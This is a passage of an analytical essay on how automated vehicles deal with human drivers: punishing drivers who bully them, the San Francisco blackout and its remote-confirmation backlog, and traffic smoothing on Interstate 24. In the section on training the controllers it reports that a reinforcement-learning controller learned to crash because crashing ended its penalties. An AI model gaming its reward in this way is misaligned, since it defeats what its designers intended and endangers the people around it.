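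Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a car can delay people to discourage them from exploiting it. In an online game, a person and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever started closer had the right of way. In each of 20 rounds, players earned 13 cents minus one cent for every two seconds they took. They could bully the car by driving onto the bridge out of turn, because it would back off to avoid a crash.

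For 18 players, the car was always cautious. For another 37 it was cautious until they bullied it, and then spent the next round punishing them. A Stackelberg punishment is the strategy that earns the punisher the most while keeping the other player's best possible reward at or below a cap θ:

maximize the car's reward, subject to the person's reward ≤ θ

With θ set at 2 cents, the car crawled across the bridge, honking all the way and blocking the player for 18 seconds. If the player then behaved, the car became cautious again. Without the cap, the car's most profitable strategy would have been to bully the player every time, and the harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge forever.

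Of the 55 players, 47 bullied the car at least once. All 16 bullies in the cautious group did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 (55 percent) in the punished group, and most of those 17 stopped after a few rounds. One player in the cautious group said "the other car was completely submissive." Only 32 percent of the cautious group called their own driving fair, compared with 73 percent of the punished group. The punishment did not make the car seem unfair, since 85 percent of the people who faced it rated the car's driving as fair, compared with 91 percent in the cautious group.

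The effect is large for such a small experiment, but it reflects two changes, because the punishing car also used its horn more. Cooper and colleagues noticed that people did not understand the car's behavior without the honking. The bigger problem is that each player met the same car 20 times, while a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may not meet that car again for months. To punish her, a company would have to recognize her across its whole fleet and keep a record of her behavior, which is far more intrusive than making her wait at a bridge. A car that crawls to punish one driver would also delay everyone behind her.

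### Why people exploit machines more than each other

Some of this behavior would also occur between human drivers. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of it is specific to machines. In nine experiments, almost 2,000 people each played an economic game once for small sums, against either a human or an AI that cooperated about as often as humans did.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The table shows the share of American participants who cooperated in the original experiments.

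| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, so distrust does not explain the gap. A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but reduces her own winnings, and the small difference between how people treated AI and human partners in that game was not statistically significant. People exploited the AI when doing so increased their own winnings. In the Reciprocity game, those who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a human.

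The result for chicken, the game closest to traffic, is among the less certain. When the researchers repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated, partly because they exploited the AI somewhat less. Cooperation in the Trust game stayed low. In all of these games, no particular person lost when the AI lost. A robotaxi, however, may have a passenger who is late for work, and another driver who can see that passenger may behave better.

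The effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, gave the same instructions in translation to 600 people in Japan. As second players in the Trust game, 56 percent cooperated with the AI and 66 percent with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were almost identical. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. These results are a good reason not to assume that a yielding policy tuned in the United States will work the same way in Japan, although the study recruited from an online labor market in each country and does not prove that exploitation is absent in Japan.

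None of these experiments measured how often people exploit automated cars on real streets. They show that many people will do it for a few cents when it is safe, and that some feel little guilt. Shirado (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, raises a related concern about ordinary cars with safety assistance. The assistance changes the risk of a crash and how much drivers control, which might weaken the habit of returning favors that normally helps drivers coordinate with each other.

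### Whether a machine should threaten people to save time

The case for making automated cars assertive is partly that people already drive this way. A driver merging onto a busy highway edges out, and other drivers make room because they aren't sure the car will stop. An automated car that can't apply any such pressure is useless in heavy traffic, which delays its passengers and the people stuck behind it. The threat can also be very small. In the simple game, a 5-in-a-million chance that the car won't yield is enough to deter someone who considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds.

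But that calculation assumes that everyone notices the threat and responds to it. Suppose a fleet meets a million pedestrians a day and 1 percent of them, such as small children and people looking at their phones, walk out in front of a car anyway. If each of these 10,000 people faces a 5-in-a-million chance that the car won't stop, the fleet hits one of them about every 20 days.

This would still come out ahead in a weighted sum. By the game's own valuation, the collisions are equivalent to losing an average of 50,000 seconds a day, while yielding 5 seconds to every pedestrian would delay the fleet by a total of 5 million. This is the aggregation problem again, and it supports a hard rule that a car must never choose to risk hitting someone to save time. There is another reason to distrust the game as a guide to conduct. Soni and Fox note that when one player is stronger, as a car is, the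 best strategy has the stronger player yield less while the weaker one yields as often as before. The car would get through more often because it is more dangerous, which is no reason to give it priority.

Soni and Fox also describe a milder threat, in which the car invades people's personal space instead of hitting them, and cite theoretical work suggesting that this could replace the risk of a collision. If the low crash cost in their experiment reflects discomfort, the milder threat may be enough. A car that creeps forward at walking pace when it has the right of way, and can still stop before touching anyone, seems acceptable to me, unlike one with a random chance of not braking. But people may learn that it will eventually stop and then ignore the car, as the three volunteers who tested the switch did.

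Penalizing people with delay, as on the one-lane bridge, is more acceptable than putting them in danger, but it works only where the same parties meet repeatedly, which they don't on most streets. The case for assertiveness is strongest where a passenger's safety is at stake. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports a vandalism incident that left a robotaxi passenger "helpless and in grave danger." If attackers can hold a car in place by standing in front of it, its designers should give the passenger some way to escape. Even then, backing away or calling for help is better than driving at people.

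### Signals, road design and fines

Many people who block a machine haven't noticed it or don't know where it is going. For them, a polite request may be enough. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a robot that could ask for room by moving, speaking, pulling in its arm or lightly touching a person. These requests resolved freezing and improved people's opinion of the robot. A car has fewer options, but it can use lights, a screen or a short sound to show that it is about to go. The experience with the horn on the bridge suggests that people also need to understand why a machine is acting as it is. Signals will do little to stop people who understand what the machine is doing and cut in anyway.

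Road design can settle who yields. A traffic light gives each side a turn, and the designer can limit how long either side waits. Michieli and Badia suggest physical barriers and rules that take priority away from pedestrians in some places. These would work on people who exploit the cars, but they also take routes away from everyone else who walks, so a city that builds them for robotaxis is inconveniencing pedestrians to make up for the cars' limitations. I would start with signals at the few crossings where pedestrian demand is high enough to keep traffic from moving.

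Michieli and Badia's second version of the game adds a fine of 15 points for crossing out of turn and raises the value of yielding to 15, on the grounds that yielding is now the correct behavior. Together, these changes make yielding the cyclist's best choice, and the automated car goes first. The fine alone wouldn't be enough. In the first version, riding out in front of a stopping car is worth 20 to the cyclist and yielding as it stops is worth 3, so a fine of 15 would still leave riding out ahead, at 5. The second version also assumes that every offender pays. If police catch one in a hundred, the fine has to be a hundred times as large to have the same effect on a cyclist who weighs the payoffs this way.

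An automated car could easily record every offense, which would make fines more certain. It would also turn each robotaxi into a police camera recording people who never agreed to use it. That much surveillance seems excessive for saving a few seconds at a crossing, though it may be reasonable for drivers who repeatedly force cars to brake hard, since they endanger others.

### The San Francisco blackout

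Caution can also stop a whole fleet when no one is exploiting that caution. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker and waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

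According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

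The figure of over 1,500 is a count of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Some accounts misread it as a count of cars, including SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority, which describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo points out that some came from ordinary congestion. The SFCTA summary also says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

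SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Two other cars got in the way of fire crews, including those responding to the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency warns that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and that busy staff left many incidents unreported.

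Confirmation checks take little staff time when one car in a thousand needs one. In the blackout, hundreds of cars needed one at the same time, for the same reason. If remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, 60 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes. The waiting cars block others, which may then need help as well. Smith, a law professor, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could have caused delays to spiral in this way. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and thinks this is hard to fix if the software treats each car as independent.

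Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance. His view is supported by the thousands of dark signals the cars crossed, and a car that drives blindly through a dark junction could do far more harm than one that waits. But even a stop that ends by itself can hold up an ambulance, and at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering researcher at George Mason University, who thinks the outage shows that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

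Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. These are sensible fixes for traffic lights that lose power, but the next emergency may be different. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks, and Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor citing reports that manual overrides for public safety "did not work as designed."

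A more general fix would change what the car does while it waits. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe stopping condition to include a minimum standard that excludes pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Under that standard, a car that gets no answer would have to keep moving safely or pull out of the way. The coordinator should also stop sending cars into an area once requests arrive faster than they can be answered, and it should start by clearing the cars that are blocking the most others. Clearing ambulance routes should come before everything else, since a car that stops there to protect one person may be endangering another.

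## Smoothing traffic in which most drivers are human

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it. An automated car can also help the drivers behind it by changing speed gently, which lets them do the same. A few such cars might therefore smooth traffic that consists mostly of human drivers. How well this works depends on the reactions of drivers who have not agreed to take part.

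### How a small speed change becomes a jam

Dense traffic sometimes stops and starts even though nothing is blocking the road. Engineers call this pattern a stop-and-go wave or phantom jam. Cars drive forward through the wave, but the wave moves backward along the road because new cars join it from behind while those at the front pull away.

A car-following equation describes how a driver reacts to the car ahead. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give this example:

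acceleration = a × (v_ahead − v)/h² + b × (V(h) − v)

Here v is the driver's speed, v_ahead is the speed of the car ahead, h is the distance between the two cars, and V(h) is the driver's preferred speed at that distance. The first term moves her speed toward that of the car ahead, more strongly when the car is close. The second moves her speed toward V(h). The constants a and b set the strength of each term.

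A line of cars is string stable if a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from one car to the next. For this equation, that is true when

V′(h) ≤ b/2 + a/h²

where V′(h) is how much faster the driver wants to go for each extra meter of distance. Traffic becomes unstable when drivers care a lot about distance but are slow to adjust their speed. A driver who brakes late gets too close, so she has to brake harder than the driver ahead of her did, and the next driver has to brake harder still.

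Suppose the cars are 10 meters apart, with a = 15, b = 0.5 and V′ = 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.4, so the line is unstable. If the first driver's speed rises and falls by 1 mile per hour every 20 seconds, the variation grows by about 6 percent with each car, reaching about 3 miles per hour after 20 cars and about 10 after 40.

Automating cars doesn't smooth traffic by itself. Adaptive cruise control, which many new cars have, holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap to the car ahead. Conventional systems are string unstable, meaning they make traffic waves worse, according to *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024).

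### One controlled car on a ring road

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment with 22 cars on a circular road 230 meters around. The ring had no merges, hills or traffic lights that could cause a jam. According to Ameli and colleagues, drivers amplified small variations in the speed of the car ahead until a wave formed, as the equations predict.

Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in Arizona with one automated car added. Hayat and colleagues report that the ring was 260 meters around and held 22 cars, 21 of them with human drivers, though other accounts from the same research group give one car fewer. The researchers told the drivers to close the gap ahead while driving safely, but did not tell them what the experiment was for. The cars started evenly spaced and reached the same speed, but waves soon appeared, and the automated car then eliminated them.

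*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the variance of the cars' speeds fell by 50 to 80 percent and fuel consumption by 20 to 40 percent. Drivers also braked hard less often.

The car used a simple rule called FollowerStopper, which keeps it at a fixed desired speed unless it gets too close to the car ahead. If it isn't closing in, it starts to slow at a gap of 6 meters and aims for a complete stop at 4.5 meters. These distances grow with the square of the closing speed. At a closing speed of 3 meters per second, the car starts to slow at 15 meters and aims to stop at 7.5.

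This works because the desired speed is close to the average speed of the traffic. The automated car lets the gap grow when the car ahead speeds away, so it can brake more gently when the car ahead brakes. The drivers behind it see a car moving at a nearly constant speed.

The ring made the task easier than a highway would. It had only one lane, so nobody could cut in or overtake. A wave also passed through the same automated car on every lap, so a single car could weaken it repeatedly, whereas on an open road a wave meets each car only once.

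### The Interstate 24 controller

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES Consortium tried to smooth traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They used 100 ordinary cars, a mix of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The software controlled only the speed of each car, while a driver steered and could switch the software on or off like normal cruise control.

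Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a system with two layers. A central speed planner runs on a server, and a separate controller runs in each car. Together they work like this:

1. The planner gets average speeds from INRIX, a traffic-data company, for stretches of road about half a mile long. New figures arrive every minute but describe traffic about three minutes earlier.
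2. Each controlled car also reports its own speed and position every second.
3. The planner combines the two sources and tries to correct for the delay.
4. It turns the result into a smooth profile of target speeds, so that cars approaching a jam slow down earlier and more gradually.
5. The cars receive these targets over the mobile network. Each car's controller then decides what to do, using the target and what its own sensors detect.

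In three minutes at 30 miles per hour, a car covers a mile and a half, or about three of the planner's stretches of road, and the wave moves too. Lee and colleagues cite research that found delays of up to 10 minutes. A car that simply drove at the target speed might slow down for a jam that had already gone.

The cars' controllers therefore treated the target as a rough guide. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, reports a simulation of the controller with and without the planner's targets. In the test with the most traffic waves, the controller improved fuel economy by 20 percent with the targets and by 17 percent without them, which suggests that most of the benefit came from how the car reacted to the car directly ahead.

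The software could request an acceleration on the RAV4, but on the Rogue and the Cadillac it could only change the set speed and following gap of the car's own cruise control, as a driver does with buttons on the steering wheel. Working through the cruise control made the control less precise but kept the carmaker's safety features working.

Hayat and colleagues designed one of the controllers for the RAV4. It works out three accelerations and uses the lowest. One brings the car toward its target speed, another anticipates braking by the car ahead, and the third keeps the car below a safe speed:

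v_safe = √(2B × (gap − reserve + v_ahead²/(2B_ahead)))

B is the hardest the automated car can brake, B_ahead is the same for the car ahead, and the reserve is a distance the automated car always keeps free. Suppose the car ahead is going 10 meters per second, the gap is 30 meters, and the reserve is 5 meters. If B is 3 meters per second squared and B_ahead is 6, the safe speed is about 14 meters per second. Below that speed, the automated car can stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The guarantee fails if someone makes an unsafe lane change into the gap.

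If the planner's data are missing, the controller uses the average speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of one wave, plus a small correction if the gap has become too large. This is the same idea as on the ring, except that the car has to estimate the average speed itself.

### How reinforcement learning trained the controllers

Researchers trained other controllers with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually changes its behavior to score higher. Jang and colleagues trained theirs in a one-lane simulation. A lead car repeated a real drive recorded on Interstate 24, an automated car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the automated car. They chose a car-following equation that made waves grow, so that the software would have waves to smooth.

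The researchers first penalized the controller for the automated car's own fuel use and for hard acceleration. It learned to crash, apparently because a crash ended the penalties. They then added a penalty for leaving the permitted range of gaps, but the crashes continued, and most of the resulting controllers made fuel economy worse. Even those that saved fuel for the automated car did not help the traffic behind it.

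The third version counted the fuel used by all 25 cars and trained over a longer period. The crashes stopped and simulated fuel economy rose by 20 percent, but the car kept the largest gap it was allowed. A small penalty for large gaps fixed that, and the planner's target speeds became an input to the controller. In the version for the road, the score at each moment was

reward = 1 − c₁ × acceleration² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ × (1 if the gap is outside its limits, otherwise 0)

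The constants c₁ to c₄ set how much each term matters. Like any weighted sum, this one can reward a bad trade-off. For example, Jang and colleagues point out that stopping saves the most fuel at each moment.

A less extreme form of the problem appeared in simulations of free-flowing traffic. A controller trained for low speeds saved a lot of fuel but cut the average speed of all the cars by 27.5 percent with one version of the planner and 34 percent with another. The team therefore used it only below 60 miles per hour and trained a second controller for higher speeds. After complaints about comfort in test drives, the team also limited the speed setting to at most 15 miles per hour below or 5 above the car's average speed over the previous second.

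The final controller checked only whether there was a car within about 80 meters ahead, not the exact distance to it. This let it run on nearly all of the 100 cars instead of just a few. Each car's own cruise control still measured the distance and braked when necessary.

### Simulated savings

Lichtlé and colleagues claim, based on a simulation, that controlling 4 percent of cars can save over 15 percent of fuel. They tested their controller on six recorded drives that it had not trained on, with 200 cars following each drive. The table shows the improvement in miles per gallon for all cars together. The penetration rate is the share of cars in traffic that are automated.

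| Recorded drive | 4% automated, no lane changes | 4% automated, with lane changes | 10% automated, no lane changes | 10% automated, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Second-largest gain at 4% without lane changes | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Most stop-and-go waves | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all six | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

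With lane changes and 4 percent automated cars, miles per gallon rose by about 9 percent on average. Only the drive with the most waves reached 15 percent. Its gain of 15.4 percent corresponds to about 13 percent less fuel, but the number of cars getting through fell by 5 percent.

The simulated drivers are another reason for caution. Each follows an equation that the researchers adjusted to produce waves, so if real drivers are steadier, the simulation has more waves to smooth than a real road would. Jang and colleagues report that automating a tenth of the cars cut fuel use by 25 percent in an earlier simulation of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. But Vinitsky, in *From sim-to-real*, calls the waves in that model "very unrealistic", and the team switched to replaying recorded drives to correct this.

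### What the cameras measured

The clearest field result comes from a single car. On November 16, 2022, Hayat and colleagues ran their controller on a RAV4 in the third of four lanes during the morning rush hour. 276 roadside cameras recorded the paths of the vehicles around it. The researchers then compared traffic ahead of the car with traffic behind it as a wave passed through.

The speed variance was 52 percent lower behind the car than in front of it: 9.4 square meters per second squared over the 400 meters behind, compared with 19.6 over the 1,400 meters ahead. The typical deviation from the average speed fell from 4.4 to 3.1 meters per second. In the leftmost lane, which had no automated car in the area, the same wave continued throughout.

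The effect faded with distance, and speed swings returned about 600 meters behind the car. When Hayat and colleagues included all the traffic up to 1,000 meters behind it, the reduction was only 22 percent, and at 1,400 meters the variance was 5 percent higher than in front of it.

This is good evidence that one car can smooth a wave for the drivers close behind it. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because it covers one car and one wave. The traffic in front is also an imperfect comparison, since a wave can change as it moves along the road even without smoothing. Comparison with the other lane helps rule this out, but lanes differ too. In slow traffic, the controller sometimes switched off, and the driver had to follow its commands by hand while a researcher read them from a screen.

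The full fleet's effect on traffic is harder to judge. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cars drove 22,752 miles over five days, with at most 58 of them controlling traffic toward Nashville at once. During the busiest two hours of the last day, they made up 2.0 to 2.7 percent of traffic across all four lanes, or 2.7 to 3.6 percent in the three lanes they used. The paper evaluates the equipment rather than what the controllers did to traffic. The team also changed the software during the week, which makes it harder to credit any one controller with an improvement.

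Reports of the test often mention fuel savings of 15 to 20 percent for drivers near the controlled cars. This claim is separate from the similar simulated figure of over 15 percent. The cameras didn't measure how much fuel other people's cars burned, so it has to be estimated by running their recorded speeds through a model of fuel use. Drivers who end up behind a controlled car may also differ from those who don't, for example because hurried drivers change lanes. Hayat and colleagues' measurements make some saving plausible, since smoother driving uses less fuel, but they don't establish its size. Until a comparison accounts for these differences, 15 to 20 percent is best treated as a preliminary estimate.

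### What human drivers do with the gap

An automated car smooths traffic by leaving a gap, and a gap attracts other drivers. If someone cuts in, the automated car may have to brake, which can start the kind of wave it was meant to prevent. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the acceleration-based controllers a separate mode for lane changes, which restores a safe gap gradually. A very close cut-in could switch Hayat and colleagues' controller off altogether.

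The simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues used recorded lane changes to estimate how often drivers would cut in, depending on the gap and on the speed of the car ahead. On one drive with many traffic waves and 4 percent automated cars, lane changes cut the gain from 17 to 8 percent. On calmer drives, the gain was sometimes larger with lane changes. More cars also got through because human drivers filled space that the automated cars had left empty, so cut-ins can increase the road's capacity even when they make smoothing less effective.

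A designer can discourage cut-ins by leaving a smaller gap. In the simulation, larger maximum gaps saved more fuel but usually let fewer cars through. The cruise control on the Nissans limited the choice to gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

Deterring cut-ins uses extra fuel in other settings too. *Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency in a Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles* (2018) simulated an automated car timing its approach to a green light. Approaching slowly used the least fuel if no one interfered, but a driver who cut in could make the car miss the light. Approaching faster used more fuel than an uninterrupted slow approach but kept others from cutting in, and it still improved fuel economy by over 12 percent compared with having to stop.

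A driver who overtakes a controlled car escapes the smoothing, but the drivers behind her can close the space she leaves and still have a steady car to follow. The main danger is that many drivers move to the same lane at once and cause a new wave there. On Interstate 24, the controlled cars stayed out of the leftmost lane, so impatient drivers could use it to pass.

A driver who stays behind an automated car has little choice but to follow it, but she can still spoil the smoothing effect by closing in, braking hard and then speeding up again. Nice and colleagues argue that simulation can't capture how people respond to a team of automated cars, so they built equipment for testing on real roads. The measurements published so far describe traffic near one car in one wave, so they can't show whether drivers would learn over months to recognize the cars and move into the gaps they leave.

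### More automated cars, and more varied drivers

The car-following example shows why the penetration rate matters. Suppose each human driver increases a speed variation by 6 percent and automated cars are evenly spaced in one lane. To stop the variation from growing, each automated car must undo the growth caused by all the human drivers between it and the automated car ahead.

| Automated cars | Human drivers between them | Growth between them | Share of the variation each automated car may pass on |
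|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.7 times | 60% |
| 4% | 24 | 4 times | 25% |
| 2.5% | 39 | 9 times | 11% |

When 10 percent of cars are automated, each one can smooth the traffic easily. At 2.5 percent, each has to absorb nearly the whole wave, which takes a large gap. The human drivers' behavior matters as much as their number. If each driver increased the variation by 8 percent instead of 6, it would grow more than sixfold between automated cars when 4 percent of cars are automated, and each automated car could pass on only 16 percent of the variation that reached it.

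This calculation also helps interpret the fading effect on Interstate 24. In the three lanes the fleet used, about one in every 28 to 37 vehicles was controlled. If vehicles in slow traffic are about 20 meters apart, the next controlled car would be 560 to 740 meters behind on average, which is about where the speed swings returned. The fleet might have been just dense enough to keep waves down if its cars had been evenly spaced, but cars entering in groups would leave long stretches without a controlled car.

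Road capacity depends on the gaps drivers choose. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) trained simulated cars to drive cautiously or aggressively, depending on a setting for the time gap they try to keep. Replacing all human drivers with these cars raised road capacity by about 7.5 percent, but the result was sensitive to how the gaps varied from car to car.

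A rough calculation shows that a fleet of cautious automated cars can reduce a road's capacity even while it makes traffic smoother. Suppose cars travel at 25 meters per second and each takes up 7 meters of road, including the distance it would keep when stopped. One lane can then carry about 2,810 cars an hour if every car keeps a time gap of 1 second, about 2,350 if half keep a gap of 1.5 seconds instead, and about 2,020 if they all do. Kumar and colleagues also cite field experiments in which the capacity of a road with adaptive cruise control depended heavily on the gap setting.

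The headline result is a 29 percent improvement in the cars' fuel efficiency, which is not the same as using 29 percent less fuel per mile. It applies only above 50 kilometers per hour. Below that speed, the improvement was 1.9 percent. Stop-and-go traffic is mostly slow, so the larger figure is of little use for judging the effect on jams. The comparison again used an equation to simulate the human drivers.

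### Intersections with a minority of automated cars

Automated cars have less opportunity to influence traffic at an intersection, because the signal splits traffic into separate groups and a car can affect only the cars behind it. If 10 percent of cars are automated, a queue of ten cars in one lane has a 65 percent chance of including at least one. But on average, only about 41 percent of the queue is automated or behind an automated car. The rest respond to the signal and to human drivers.

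The 2025 controller by Sekar and Nezamoddini works mainly through the traffic signal. It sets the length of each green light, the clearance time between phases, and how traffic should divide among the lanes. It assumes that automated cars react in 0.1 seconds and human drivers in 1.5. In simulation, it reduced traffic violations by up to 29.2 percent compared with traditional methods, and also cut delay.

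Because automated cars react faster, a queue of them can clear a green light sooner, so a signal that only minimizes delay may give them more green time and leave human drivers waiting. Sekar and Nezamoddini counter this with a penalty for unequal waits, and report that their fairness ratio improved to 1.59. If this is the ratio between the two groups' waits, one group still waited 59 percent longer than the other.

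Traffic signals have an advantage over smoothing because everyone can see them and knows what they require. Automated cars could influence drivers between signals by pacing a queue, as in the 2018 simulation, but only when one of those cars happens to be near the front. Kumar and colleagues adapted their 2026 highway model from a controller they had designed in 2025 for signalized intersections, removing the terms for signals. Evidence from real intersections would have to show that a few automated cars can help the drivers behind them without making those drivers miss the green light.

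### Drivers who never agreed to it

The drivers behind the controlled cars on Interstate 24 did not choose to take part in an experiment. Whether they lost any freedom depends on what they could have done otherwise.

Drivers behind the controlled cars lost very little in a stop-and-go wave. A driver in dense traffic already has to match the speed of the car ahead, and a trucker who leaves a long gap affects the people behind in much the same way without asking them. Smoothing mostly takes away the chance to speed up for a few seconds before braking again. In Jang and colleagues' simulation of a wave, the low-speed controller reduced average speed by about 2 percent, which adds 12 seconds to a 10-minute drive. Drivers got better fuel economy, and they could still change lanes or leave the highway.

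One objection is that the planner, unlike a trucker, is trying to manage other people. The planner can also act through many cars at once, and the drivers it influences don't know it exists. They can ignore a speed recommendation on a sign or in an app, but they can avoid a slow car only by passing it, which they couldn't do if controlled cars filled every lane at the same speed.

The objection is much stronger in free-flowing traffic. In the simulation where average speed fell by 27.5 percent, fuel economy rose from about 37 to 49 miles per gallon, so a planner designed mainly to save fuel would rate this a success. On a 10-mile trip, each driver would lose about three minutes. Some people would accept that trade, but the planner would be making it for everyone, including someone driving to a hospital. A public authority can also slow traffic with a variable speed limit, but drivers can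 see the limit and hold the authority responsible for it.

The loss of autonomy therefore comes more from what the system prevents people from doing than from its influence on them. Absorbing a traffic wave without each driver's consent seems acceptable, because that consent would be impossible to get and the driver gives up almost nothing. Holding people well below the speed at which they could safely and legally travel needs public approval, even if it saves fuel.

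Designers can build this distinction into the controller. It should stop slowing traffic when the road ahead is clear, and a fleet should always leave a lane for overtaking. The Nashville team did some of this by using a different controller above 60 miles per hour and keeping its cars out of the leftmost lane. A permanent system should also publish its objective, the most delay it may cause, and what it needs to record, so that drivers who never agreed to it can at least find out what it is doing and object. Nice and colleagues suggest that a long-term fleet could process data inside the cars and avoid storing sensitive information.

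## Advising people who may ignore the advice

People who receive advice can ignore it, unlike the drivers behind the smoothing cars near Nashville, who had nothing to accept or refuse. A driver can disregard a suggested speed, a householder can turn the thermostat back down, and a packer can choose a different box. A coordinator that plans as if everyone will comply gets its totals wrong and may do more harm than if it had given no advice.

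### Planning for partial compliance

The value of a piece of advice depends on how likely people are to follow it:

expected benefit = P(followed) × benefit if followed + (1 − P(followed)) × benefit if ignored

Suppose a navigation app can suggest one of two detours. The first saves 10 minutes for each driver who takes it, but it looks like a long way around and only 20 percent of drivers do. The second saves 6 minutes, and 60 percent take it. If ignored advice has no effect, suggesting the first saves an average of 2 minutes per driver advised and suggesting the second saves 3.6, so the app should suggest the second, even though it saves less time for each driver who takes it.

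When a coordinator advises many people, the main risk is misjudging all of them in the same way. If it wants 300 drivers to leave a highway and expects half to comply, it advises 600. As long as the drivers decide independently, the number who leave will usually be within about 25 of the target. But if rain or a radio report raises compliance to 70 percent, 420 drivers leave and the jam moves to the side road. The coordinator would do better to advise 200 drivers, count how many leave, and adjust the next batch. Collecting more data about individual drivers wouldn't fix the problem.

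People also follow advice late and loosely. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, model a driver who receives speed advice like this:

driver's speed = speed advised σ seconds ago + m + k

The delay σ is between 2 and 6 seconds. The habit m is a fixed amount by which the driver goes over or under the advised speed, up to 7.5 meters per second. The last term, k, is random variation, typically about 1 meter per second. Every driver in this model follows the advice in some way, so the model doesn't cover drivers who ignore it altogether. Aviation has a longer history of planning for imprecise compliance. Hasan and colleagues point out that designers of airborne collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend, allow for pilots who follow the instruction inaccurately.

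### Speed advice for one driver

Hasan and colleagues use advice to do the job that the automated cars did in the last section, with a single human driver smoothing the traffic behind her. Their system works in a cycle:

1. A base policy takes the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and picks a speed.
2. A neural network examines the driver's recent driving and summarizes it as a few numbers that describe how she responds to advice.
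3. A second policy uses those numbers to add a correction to the base speed.
4. The speedometer shows the result as a red line inside a green band, and the driver only has to stay within the band.
5. The advice stays the same for 5, 7 or 10 seconds, whatever she does, and then the cycle starts again.

The base policy is called piecewise constant because its advice changes in steps, with each instruction held for several seconds. Holding each instruction matters because drivers respond with a delay. Under the driver model, a driver spends on average only 24 percent of a 5-second instruction responding to it, and the rest of the time she is still acting on an earlier one. Her share of time spent on the current instruction rises to 43 percent for 7-second instructions and 60 percent for 10-second ones. But longer instructions are more likely to become outdated, since a car going 7 meters per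 second covers 70 meters in 10 seconds.

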